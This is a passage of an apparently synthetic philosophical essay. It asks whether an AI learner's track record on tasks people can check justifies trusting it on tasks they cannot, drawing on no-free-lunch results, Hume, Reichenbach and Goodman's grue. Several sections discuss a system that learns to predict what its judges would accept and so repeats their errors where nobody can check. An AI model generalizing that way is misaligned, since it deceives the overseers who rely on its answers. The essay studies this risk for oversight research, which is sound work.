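# Pragmatic vindication and meta-induction as reasons to trust a learner on tasks humans cannot check

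## Why trust on unchecked tasks rests on inductive bias

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor who has seen a drug help a hundred patients expects it to help the next, and a machine learning system trained on a million labelled photographs labels a new one. Neither conclusion follows from the observations by logic alone, and philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have asked what could justify it. The question becomes practical when people cannot verify a system's answers. They must then judge the system by its track record, meaning its scored results on the tasks they could verify. Two proposals from the philosophy of induction, pragmatic vindication and meta-induction, offer reasons to rely on an inductive method without first assuming it is reliable.

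A learner's conclusions about unseen cases depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization to another when both fit its data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, start from the example of the sunrise. The sun has risen every day so far, but this does not entail that it will rise tomorrow, so anyone who expects it to rise has assumed some structure in the world. A bias can be a restriction, as in a program that fits only straight lines, or a preference, as in a program that can fit any curve but chooses the smoothest. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the designers of large neural networks did not intend the bias these networks have, and that identifying it as a preference for simple models does not explain why that preference is a good one.

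### Why data never settle an unseen case

Ebtekar and colleagues use a short count to make the dependence on bias exact. Suppose a function assigns one of k possible values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its value at m of them. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of the k values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions have that value there. Each possible value at that input therefore belongs to exactly one in k of the functions that fit.

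Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, as both inputs and values. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to say what f(0) is. There are 19^16 functions that agree with the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and for each of the 19 possible values of f(0) there are 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion. Most people guess that f(x) = x and answer 0. But consider a rival,

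f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

computed modulo 19, which means that the count returns to 0 after 18 as the hours on a clock return to 1 after 12. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, the product vanishes, and f₂ agrees with the data perfectly. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
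| f₂(x) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Because 19 is a prime number, the product is zero only where one of its brackets is zero. The two functions therefore disagree at every one of the sixteen inputs that the learner has not seen. The formula for f₂ looks contrived, and one would like to dismiss it as the more complicated of the two, but that is already a preference that the three observations do not supply. (Nor does it help to ask for a function from a small family, since f₂ belongs to a family exactly as small as the family of straight lines.)

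Suppose someone draws fitting functions at random, tests each on some held-out inputs, and keeps the first that passes. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this function still does no better than chance on inputs outside the original data and the held-out set. The test only increases m, the number of observed inputs, and the same counting argument applies to the remaining inputs. A track record is a test of this kind, so a longer one only increases m further.

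Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, count the successes of learners instead. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous bowls only, whether the next bowl will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, sensible or not, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule therefore does as well as a coin toss. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

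Counting histories shows that all learners are equally good only if every history gets equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified equal weights. Weighting histories equally amounts to assuming a universe in which the past carries no information about the future, so all learners fare alike there. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights, which is that any learner that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Some biases may still suit our world far better than others, but the weaker claim implies that every such learner has a bias, and that trust in its answers on unseen cases is partly trust in that bias.

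### Where a student's surplus comes from

Trust depends most on inductive bias when a learner does better than its teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model (the student) trains on the labels of a weaker model (the supervisor) and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues reported this effect in 2023 with a GPT-4-level student and a GPT-2-level supervisor. People who train a system to outperform human experts would be in the supervisor's position.

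A student that reproduces every label reproduces every mistake among them. To improve on its supervisor, it must either answer correctly where the supervisor gave no label or depart from the labels only where they are wrong, and the labels don't show where that is.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple example in which students learn to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The supervisor is a pair of crude rules that label a review favourable if it contains "incredible", unfavourable if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leave it unlabelled. One student represents each review only as a collection of separate words. It can match every label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, without learning anything beyond the two rules.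 Another student, which works from a pretrained representation of sentences, corrects some of the rules' mistakes and does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word. Both students received the same labels, so the difference in what they learned must come from the students themselves.

One can also hold the student fixed and vary the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, note that a label is the truth plus the supervisor's error, so adding a quantity to the truth and subtracting it from the error leaves the label unchanged. They use this to construct two worlds with the same labels but different truths. In both, u, z and v are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and the supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z in both worlds.

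In one world the truth is ½u + v. The supervisor was right about v, so the student does worse by ignoring it, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against the supervisor's 3.25. In the other world the truth is −½u − v. Here the supervisor had the sign of v wrong, and the student does better by ignoring it, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The labels and the student are the same in both worlds, and more unlabelled examples would not reveal which world is actual. The student's bias is that it ignores v, and whether that bias helps depends on a fact about the truth that the labels do not determine.

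Trust still rests on inductive bias when a modern student brings prior knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the student's advantage to pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns from a large general body of data. It derives this advantage under conditions that include a limit on the supervisor's systematic error. Part of what the student adds therefore comes from other data. But relative to the supervisor's labels, this prior learning acts as a bias, because it decides between generalizations that fit the labels equally well. The student also needed an earlier bias to generalize from its pre-training data to new cases, because the count above applies to those data as well.

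The student also doesn't need to be the larger model. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student and supervisor are linear functions from the same class. The student is trained on a limited number of labelled inputs, and its gain comes from taking the minimum-norm solution (the one with the smallest coefficients overall), which prevents it from copying the supervisor exactly.

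### Tasks that people cannot check

A task is checkable when people can reliably judge whether its answers are right, with a reasonable amount of resources and soon enough for the judgment to be useful. Tasks can be uncheckable for different reasons, and the reason affects what we can infer from a learner's track record.

Some tasks take too much time or money to check. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts domains where a unit test or a mathematical solver can check answers quickly and cheaply with domains that depend on slow, expensive evaluation, for instance by human annotators. Checking may become harder, since *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) predicts that future models will produce solutions too technical or cross-disciplinary for any single person to verify. For example,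 it might take a panel of specialists to judge a treatment plan for a patient with heart, kidney and nerve disease, and no hospital can convene a panel for every plan.

Other tasks become checkable only later. In the nineteenth century most physicists accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a mistaken expert judgement that stood until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 corrected it. The paper is concerned with the judgement that a new AI system is safe to release. Releasing the system might reveal that this judgement was mistaken, but the check could come too late to be useful, because the system would already be in a position to do harm.

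Some answers can never be checked. For example, there is a true answer to what a person now dead was thinking on an afternoon that left no trace, but no later discovery will reveal it. When checking is only expensive or slow, people can still check a few answers and learn something about the rest, but they can't sample this way when none of the answers can be checked.

People can also wrongly believe that they have checked an answer. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria of success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down the criteria for recognizing a bus in a photograph, yet people recognize buses reliably. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a related distinction within AI safety research between work that experiments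 or formal methods can test and conceptual work that they cannot. Where human judgement is systematically flawed, approval measures how convincing an answer is, so approved answers should not count as successes in the learner's track record.

### The inference and its two steps

The reasoning that leads from a good record to trust on uncheckable tasks can now be set out in full.

1. The learner has done well on the checkable tasks it has attempted so far.
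2. Where its answers went beyond its data, they depended on its inductive bias.
3. A bias that has served well on past checkable tasks will serve well on future checkable tasks.
4. A bias that serves well on checkable tasks, past and future, also serves well on uncheckable tasks.
5. Therefore the learner's bias will serve well on uncheckable tasks, and its answers to them deserve trust.

Observation supports the first premise, and the counting result supports the second. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the other two. One extends the argument from the past to the future, which raises Hume's problem of induction. The other extends it from tasks humans can check to tasks they cannot, and even a complete answer to Hume would not justify that premise.

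Suppose people can only ever check the inputs 4, 8 and 11 in the example with nineteen numbers. Suppose also that the future is guaranteed to resemble the past, so that a function's values never change. A learner that computes f₁ and a learner that computes f₂ will then both get perfect scores however many times people repeat the checks, even though the two learners always give different outputs for 0.

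Researchers worry about a version of this case in practice. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a plan to train an AI system on questions people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will also honestly answer questions they can't. Training might produce a system that reports what it has worked out about the world, or one that predicts what a human would say. Both will do well on the training questions and on new questions of the same sort. On questions that exceed human knowledge, the system that predicts human answers will repeat human errors.

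Bowkis and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether performance on an easier training task carries over to the task people care about from the question of whether it survives the shift from training to deployment. The shift to deployment worries them less, because developers can continue to train a system on data from its use. That training requires scores, which remain available on future checkable tasks, so developers will discover when a bias stops working, though perhaps only after some harm. Uncheckable tasks provide no scores, and, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, nobody can directly measure how well a system generalizes to a task on which nobody can evaluate it. They also deny that models trained largely on verifiable problems have shown generalization to uncheckable tasks by learning to write well. Although writing has no clear criteria of success, people judge it reliably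 enough to train on, which makes it a checkable task.

The inference has three candidate justifications. The first is the learner's record. People commonly defend a bias by its earlier successes, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that their count also applies to learning which bias to use. The second is vindication, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed for induction. It justifies a method by showing that it serves an aim if any method does, without showing that it will succeed. The third is meta-induction, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed. It applies induction to methods instead of events, weighting their predictions by their past success, with the aim of doing at least as well in the long run as any method whose predictions are available.

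## Whether a track record can justify an inductive bias without circularity

Hume's argument threatens any defence of an inductive bias by its past successes, because it applies to every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it as a dilemma. Someone who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to be nourishing too, which presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought only two kinds of argument could support this presupposition. A demonstrative argument uses reason alone and establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. The next loaf could, without contradiction, look like the others and be poisonous, so no demonstrative argument can support the presupposition. A probable argument draws on experience, but experience is evidence about unobserved cases only if they resemble observed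 ones, so the argument assumes what it is meant to support.

The dilemma applies to methods as well as to single inferences. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, counts a method as reliable if it mostly reaches true conclusions, both in the past and in the future. Reason alone can't show that a bias is reliable in this sense, since a bias that has worked until today could fail tomorrow. Its track record can't show this either, unless past success predicts future success.

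Some philosophers have tried to prove only that inductive conclusions are probable. Donald Williams, and later David Stove, started from a theorem about samples. If a learner answers 90% of all tasks correctly, then more than 99% of random samples of a thousand tasks will show a success rate within three points of 90%. Williams and Stove argued that since most large samples match their population, the sample we have probably does too. Henderson objects that how often samples match does not settle how much confidence any particular sample deserves. Other critics objected that the argument works only for random samples. Its defenders replied that we need not know that a sample is random, provided that we have no reason to think the sampling favours some members of the population. This reply fails for a track record that is meant to represent all tasks, because we know that the record leaves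 out every uncheckable task.

### Circular premises and circular rules

Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument in 1953, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to support that same rule, without including the rule's reliability as a premise.

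The argument "This bias has worked, so it will work" can take either form. In the premise-circular form, the premises are that the bias has worked so far and that it will be as reliable in the future as in the past, and the conclusion is that it will work in the future. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the second premise on the same grounds, so the argument gives them no reason to believe the conclusion.

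For the rule-circular version, suppose that a learner prefers simple generalizations and that someone is looking over its record. The record fits the hypothesis that this preference works on all tasks, and it also fits the hypothesis that the preference works on all tasks until today. The person chooses the hypothesis about all tasks because it is simpler. No premise mentions the reliability of simplicity, but the person has used a preference for simplicity to conclude that a preference for simplicity is reliable. (If the learner's bias is unlike any human one, the argument is not circular in this way. People then judge the learner's bias by means of their own, and their own needs support.)

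Nearly everyone agrees that premise-circularity is vicious. Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, names James van Cleve, David Papineau, Peter Lipton and Stathis Psillos among the philosophers who defend rule-circular justifications. Van Cleve's defence is externalist, meaning that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer may not know. On this view, someone who reasons by a reliable rule from justified premises reaches a justified conclusion, even if they have no reason to think the rule reliable. They can therefore use induction to learn that induction is reliable.

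Another defence of circular support is that our most basic rules could not have any other kind. Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise that accepts p and that p implies q, but will not conclude q. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if p is true and p implies q then q is true, but it still does not draw the conclusion. Adding premises never helps, because the tortoise is unwilling to use the rule. Deduction therefore has no justification that would move someone who refuses to use it, so it seems unfair to demand one of induction. Frank Ramsey noted that memory is in the same position, since anyone who tests their memory has to remember the results.

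Wesley Salmon replied that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. One example is anti-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened so far.

| | Induction | Anti-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Past inductions mostly succeeded | Past anti-inductions mostly failed |
| What the rule tells its user to expect | More of the same | The opposite |
| Conclusion | Future inductions will mostly succeed | Future anti-inductions will mostly succeed |

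Schurz concludes that rule-circular arguments are worthless because they can justify opposite conclusions. He also describes someone who trusts an authority because the authority claims to be reliable. Relying on an AI system's own assessment of whether its answers to uncheckable questions are correct would be circular in the same way.

Papineau concedes that the inductive argument for induction will not persuade a sceptic or an anti-inductivist, but he thinks it still has value as a check that our beliefs are consistent. Induction could have failed this check, because if past inductions had mostly gone wrong, the rule would lead its users to expect more failures. But anti-induction also passes its own check, so passing is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

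The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may rely on a rule until we have a specific reason to doubt it, and that we have plenty of reasons to doubt anti-induction, which has usually led to false conclusions. This reply can separate induction from anti-induction only because people have seen anti-induction fail, so it cannot separate two biases that have the same perfect record and disagree only where nobody can check.

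### Whether externalism helps someone deciding now

Suppose that two hospitals each use a learner to recommend treatments, including treatments for rare cases that no doctor can judge. The learners have identical records on the cases that doctors can judge, but only the first learner's bias works on the rare cases. An externalist will hold that only the doctors using the first learner are justified in believing its recommendations for rare cases. This may be correct, but it does not help the doctors decide whether to follow the recommendations. The externalist's answer is that they should if their learner is reliable, and they cannot tell whether it is.

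Papineau anticipates the complaint that externalism gives no advice. In his chapter *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, he advises people who want to avoid error to do whatever will make their beliefs come from reliable processes, which can include adjusting their instruments. He adds that people can't foresee exactly when they will use a process, so they should aim for one that delivers true beliefs in every circumstance their information leaves open. This advice is sensible, but the doctors would not be following it if they simply trusted the learner. Their information leaves open that the learner's bias fails on rare cases, and they can't adjust it as they would an instrument, because they have no known values to compare its output with. To follow the advice, they would need to look for information that rules out such a failure.

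An externalist must also decide what counts as one process. The paper *Epistemic Circularity* calls this a thorny question for any theory that ties justification to reliability. If all of a learner's answers come from a single process, its successes on checkable tasks count towards that process's reliability. But if 5% of its tasks are uncheckable, the process could be 95% reliable and still get every uncheckable task wrong. If the answers to uncheckable tasks come from a separate process, that process has no track record. The fact that the same network produces all the answers doesn't show that they come from one process, since one network can do different things with different inputs.

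Externalism is weaker still when there is a positive reason for doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, someone who has reason to think a source unreliable cannot remove that doubt with an argument that relies on the source. People who train a learner on human judgements have such a reason, because they know that this training could produce a system that predicts what humans would say. For cases where someone has no reason for doubt but doesn't know whether the source is reliable, the article raises the objection that circular arguments make it too easy to gain knowledge of reliability.

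### Learning which bias to use

In meta-learning, a learner tries to learn the right bias from a wide range of earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch result for meta-learning, even assuming that the learner finds out everything about each problem it has met.

Suppose there are N problems, each a function that assigns one of k values to each of n inputs. There are kⁿ such functions, and any of them could be the next problem. After the learner has seen the first m problems in full, k^((N−m)n) sequences of N problems agree with what it has seen. Each of the kⁿ functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these sequences, so every possible next problem is still equally represented.

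The proof turns the whole sequence of problems into a single function. Once the kⁿ functions are numbered, a sequence of problems becomes a list of numbers, which is itself a function from positions in the sequence to numbers. The earlier count for a single function then applies, with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k.

A small case shows how this affects an inductive bias. If there are two inputs, 0 and 1, and two values, also 0 and 1, there are four possible functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. A learner will meet four problems, and the first two have both turned out to be "copy". There are sixteen possible pairs of functions for the last two problems, and each function comes third in four of them. The learner then sees that the third function gives 0 for input 0, which fits both "copy" and "always 0". Eight pairs fit this observation, four with "copy"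 in third place and four with "always 0". By this count, a bias towards "copy" learned from the first two problems does no better than a coin toss.

Evolution does not change the result. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function is correct on those three numbers. But if the original population contained every function in equal shares, eighteen in nineteen of the survivors will die on the fourth day if the number is new. Selection improves survival on new numbers only if suitable functions were more common from the start. In nature they may have been, since even simple molecular arrangements can compute simple functions, but then the population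 began with a bias that it had not learned from experience.

A similar regress arises for people who choose their methods deliberately. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) observes that if people use a procedure to decide whether a formal framework is adequate, someone has to choose that procedure too.

Like the earlier no-free-lunch results, this one counts every possibility equally, so it does not show that experience is useless. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) denies that his own no-free-lunch theorems assume that all functions are equally probable. He points out that merely saying the real world favours some functions does not help, since this leaves open which ones. He also extends the comparison to priors, which assign probabilities to all the functions. If one learner does better than another under some priors,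 it does correspondingly worse under the rest. This comparison weights all priors equally, but Wolpert regards the averaging as a mathematical tool and not as a claim about the world. On that reading, the theorems show that nobody can prefer one learner to another, each taken by itself, without assuming something about the world, but they do not predict that learners will fail.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches a similar conclusion without any weights. He considers methods that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. A method learns a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every digit correctly. The method and the digits up to that point therefore determine the whole sequence. All finite strings of digits can be put in an endless list, so the sequences a given method learns can be listed too. The sequences it fails to learn are uncountable,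 meaning that even an endless list could not contain them all. Belot also shows that no method learns every sequence that other methods learn.

A track record can still favour one bias over another for someone who already assumes something about the world, though it does not justify all of those assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss cross-validation, which chooses the learner that performs best on data held back from training, and anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that performs worst. The two do equally well on average if every possibility counts equally. But many standard methods take as input both the data and a model, in which the user sets out the patterns they are prepared to consider. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that, relative to such a model, learning theory gives good reasons to prefer cross-validation.

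### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

According to Wolpert, scientists who choose between theories by testing them assume that the theory that best predicts one experiment will probably also best predict another. The assumption applies to experiments whose results nobody knew when the theories were made. People who trust a learner on tasks they cannot check make a similar assumption, except that they can see the result of only one of the two experiments. They assume that the learner's bias works equally well whether or not people can check the task. This is in effect the fourth premise of the argument set out earlier, and people usually leave it unstated.

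The missing premise is much more specific than the principle that nature is uniform. Henderson reports that several philosophers, including John Norton, deny that all inductive inferences share one general principle. De Grefte's *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction* describes Norton's view that particular facts about a domain license the inductions people make within it. If Norton is right, we should look for the facts that would license an inference from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

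Suppose a learner transcribes old letters, and a collector lets it scan his letters but lets nobody compare the transcripts with the originals. If historians know that letters reach private collections for reasons unrelated to handwriting, they have good grounds for thinking that the learner reads the collector's letters about as well as those whose transcripts have been checked. Those grounds come from knowledge about the trade in letters, not from the learner's record. Such grounds are harder to find when a task is too difficult for humans to check, because that difficulty could also affect the learner.

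The learner's record cannot supply the missing premise by itself. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green when observed before a certain time and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes from green expects emeralds first observed later to be green, while someone who generalizes from grue expects them to be blue. We can similarly call an answer "check-right" if it is right and people can check it, or wrong and people cannot. Every success in a track record is both right and check-right, but generalizing from "right" predicts right answers on uncheckable tasks, while generalizing from "check-right" predicts wrong ones. As with f₁ and f₂, further checks will never show which prediction is correct.

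A system that predicts what humans would say gives answers that come close to being "check-right", because it repeats human errors. This makes the property harder to dismiss than grue, which most people ignore when reasoning about emeralds, even though "check-right" also looks contrived.

Successes on checkable tasks can raise confidence that a bias works on uncheckable tasks, but only up to a limit. Suppose that, before seeing any results, someone gives a probability of 0.3 to a bias working on all tasks, 0.1 to its working only on checkable tasks, and 0.6 to its working on none. A long run of successes practically excludes the last hypothesis. The successes were equally likely under the other two, so their ratio stays at three to one and their probabilities become about 0.75 and 0.25. The person's confidence that the bias works on uncheckable tasks has risen from 0.3 to about 0.75. Further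 successes on checkable tasks will never raise it above 0.75, because that limit depends on how plausible the person found the missing premise, that a bias that works on checkable tasks also works on uncheckable ones, before any results came in.

Treating some checkable tasks as if they were uncheckable cannot test the missing premise without assuming it. In such a test, people decide how far to trust the learner on those tasks before looking at the answers. If their trust proves well placed, they have learned that success carries over to tasks that nobody had yet checked, but only to ones that somebody could check. To apply the result to uncheckable tasks, they must assume that the tasks they used are a fair substitute, which is the missing premise.

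Some tasks that humans cannot check now can be checked later. If a learner's past answers to such tasks have since proved correct, that is evidence that it will answer other tasks of the same sort correctly. But tasks that stay uncheckable never enter the track record, and whatever makes them uncheckable may also make the learner's inductive bias fail on them.

The usual argument from a track record to trust on uncheckable tasks is incomplete rather than viciously circular. It needs the premise that success on checkable tasks is a guide to success on uncheckable ones. Given that premise and the assumption that past success is a guide to future success, the conclusion follows, and the argument is as strong as the support for both. The argument becomes viciously circular if someone cites the track record as evidence for the missing premise, because the record bears on uncheckable tasks only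 if that premise is already true.

A defender might recast the premise as a rule, "treat uncheckable tasks like checkable ones", and ask for the leniency that some philosophers extend to rule-circular arguments. Those philosophers are lenient because people who question induction itself have nothing more basic to appeal to. This rule is not basic in that way, since we can doubt it and still rely on induction everywhere else, and we can look for independent evidence about it, as the historians did with the letters.

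### Successes at rising difficulty

Successes on harder and harder tasks seem better evidence than the same number of successes on easy ones. Suppose people sort tasks into levels of difficulty and can check answers up to level 20. They supervise a learner only on level 1, and it does well at every level up to 20.

The chain adds evidence because a record from level 1 alone is compatible with the bias failing at any higher level, and the chain rules out such failures up to level 20. It would also reveal a gradual decline. If accuracy fell evenly from 99% at level 1 to 97% at level 20, and the trend continued, it would still be about 97% at level 21. Someone who worried that the bias worked only on easy tasks now has much less reason to worry.

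But the step from level 20 to level 21 is the first in the chain that goes from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Henderson mentions a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. By the thirty-ninth birthday this regularity has held 39 times, at a higher age each time, and it will fail on the next. We know it will fail because we understand how ages work, and we couldn't have learned it from the 39 cases alone.

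How much the chain supports trust at level 21 depends on why people cannot check there. Suppose the tasks are additions of longer and longer numbers, and people stop checking because they run out of patience. Longer sums take the same steps as shorter ones, whether or not people have the patience to check them, so a learner that has handled every length up to level 20 will probably handle slightly longer sums too. Suppose instead that people stop because they cannot follow the considerations that determine the answers at level 21. A learner that has come to predict what its judges would accept will succeed at the first twenty levels, because the judges are right there, but will start to repeat their mistakes at level 21.

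## Reichenbach's vindication of induction and its reach beyond observation

Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but he argued that people still have a good reason to use it. His argument depends on the difference between two ways of justifying a rule, which Herbert Feigl named validation and vindication in 1950. People validate a rule by deriving it from more basic rules, and they vindicate it by showing that adopting it serves some aim. For example, a logician validates a shortcut in proofs by showing that anything proved with it can also be proved with the basic rules of logic. People cannot validate the most basic rules, because there is nothing further to derive them from, but they can vindicate those rules if they agree on the aim.

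Feigl had prepared the way for this distinction much earlier. In *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction*, Feigl (1934) argued that the principle of induction is a rule rather than a claim about the world. He compared it to the rules of deduction in a system of logic, which permit certain steps from the axioms. Unlike an axiom, a rule is neither true nor false, and we can ask only whether following it suits the goal of science, which Feigl took to be a system of laws for explanation and prediction. He also recognized that induction differs from deduction in one respect, since valid deductions never lead from truths to falsehoods, whereas people who follow the inductive rule have no assurance of success.

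### The straight rule and the argument for it

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach defines the aim of induction as finding series of events in which the frequency of some outcome converges towards a limit. This makes precise the usual idea that induction aims to foresee the future. A law without exceptions is the special case in which the limit is 1. His rule for doing this, which philosophers now call the straight rule, is to estimate the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. If a learner has answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the estimate is that it will answer 70% correctly in the long run.

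The frequency of successes in the first n trials, fₙ, has a limit p if, for any margin ε, however small, there is a point in the series after which fₙ always stays within ε of p. The straight rule uses fₙ as its estimate of the limit after n trials, so if the limit exists, the rule's estimates eventually stay within any chosen margin of it. If there is no limit, every method of finding one fails. The straight rule will therefore succeed in the long run at finding a limiting frequency if success is possible at all.

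This proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. It is a demonstrative argument, of a kind Hume allowed, about the relation between a rule and an aim, and it leaves open whether the next loaf of bread will nourish anyone. A rule that always adds 0.1 to the observed frequency would fail the same test, because its estimates would settle 0.1 too high.

Reichenbach compares someone who uses induction to a patient with a serious disease. The doctor does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that nothing else can, and that is reason enough to operate. Reichenbach admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the doctor's knowledge of remedies comes from earlier inductions, while the proof about the straight rule needs no induction.

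He calls an estimate made in this spirit a posit. To posit something is to treat it as true when acting, as in a bet, without claiming to know it. Someone who bets that a fair die will not land on 1 makes an appraised posit, because they know the probability of winning is 5/6. Someone who posits a long-run frequency of 0.7 after 1,000 questions makes a blind posit, because they do not know how likely it is to be right. A blind posit is justified because its maker will keep replacing it as new observations come in, and this process leads to the limit if there is one.

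Laurence BonJour, quoted in Shaffer's *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* (2019), objected that such a justification gives no reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed, and he thought Hume had asked for too much in demanding such a reason. But BonJour's point limits how people can use a vindication. A vindication supports using a method when people have to predict somehow, but it does not support any particular degree of confidence in a prediction. It also presupposes the need to predict. Briesen notes in *In Defence of Science* that in a world without limiting frequencies, people would avoid errors by suspending judgment. They can also suspend judgment when they are free to leave a learner unused.

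### Rival rules that converge equally well

The proof also applies to many rules other than Reichenbach's straight rule, which takes the observed frequency as its estimate of the long-run frequency. A rule that adds to the observed frequency any quantity that shrinks to zero as trials accumulate will converge on the same limit, so it has the same vindication. For example, a rule could add 3/n after n trials. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the straight rule gives 0.7, while this rule gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so its user expects success practically every time in the long run.

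| Trials | Successes | Straight rule | Rival that adds 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.7 | 0.703 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7 | 0.7003 |

A rival to the straight rule can give any estimate for the data in hand and still converge. For example, a person might estimate 0.2 for the first million trials, whatever the results, and use the straight rule after that. Since people only ever have finite data, convergence alone does not exclude any estimate they might make today.

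Reichenbach knew that the straight rule had rivals but thought the choice between them mattered little, because they all agree eventually. He also argued that making no correction carries the smallest risk, since nobody knows whether a correction would speed up convergence or slow it down. Briesen adds that the rivals are more complicated and work only because they gradually approach the straight rule.

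These replies do not help much with an estimate that someone needs now. If the true long-run frequency is 0.95, then after 7 successes in 10 the rival is wrong by 0.05 and the straight rule by 0.25. Calling the rival riskier requires a view about which frequencies are likely, and the proof does not provide one. Preferring the simpler rule may be sensible, but the proof supports both rules equally, so the preference needs some other justification.

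### Linguistic invariance and its trouble with grue

Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to eliminate the rivals by arguing that they lead to contradictions. He began with normalizing conditions, which require estimates to behave as frequencies do. Each estimate must lie between 0 and 1, and if exactly one of a set of outcomes must occur, the estimates for those outcomes must add up to 1. The rival that adds 3/n to the observed frequency violates the second condition. After 7 successes in 10 trials, it gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for success and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for failure, a total of 1.6.

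Other rivals meet these conditions. One, descended from a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's, adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome to the real ones. Someone might draw a ball from an urn ten times, returning it after each draw, and get red seven times. If their language has only the words "red" and "not red", there are two possible outcomes, and the estimate for red is 8/12, or about 0.67. If it divides "not red" into "blue" and "yellow", there are three possible outcomes, and the estimate for red from the same draws is 8/13, or about 0.62.

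Salmon's second requirement, the criterion of linguistic invariance, rules this out. As Hacking (1965) explains it in *Salmon's Vindication*, a rule for making estimates should not depend on the language people use to express their information. The straight rule gives 7/10 for red however many words there are for the other colours.

But the straight rule has the same problem with predicates like Goodman's "grue". Since every observed emerald is both green and grue, the rule gives a long-run frequency of 1 for each. If people go on observing new emeralds past Goodman's cutoff date, these estimates cannot both be right, so a person who applies the rule to "green" will contradict someone who applies it to "grue", even though both have seen the same stones.

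Salmon replied that the straight rule leads to no contradiction if we suitably restrict its predicates. But linguistic invariance was supposed to make the choice of language irrelevant, and with this restriction the argument works only in an approved language. Whoever approves "green" and excludes "grue" has chosen which regularity to extend to new cases, and that choice is an inductive bias. Observations of emeralds after the date will correct anyone who chose badly, but someone who generalizes from "check-right" answers instead of right ones will never get such a correction.

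### Late convergence and series that never converge

The proof gives no bound on how many observations are needed before the estimates are close to the limit. A learner might answer its first million questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly. Its limiting frequency of correct answers would then be 0, but the straight rule would give an estimate of 1 throughout the first million questions.

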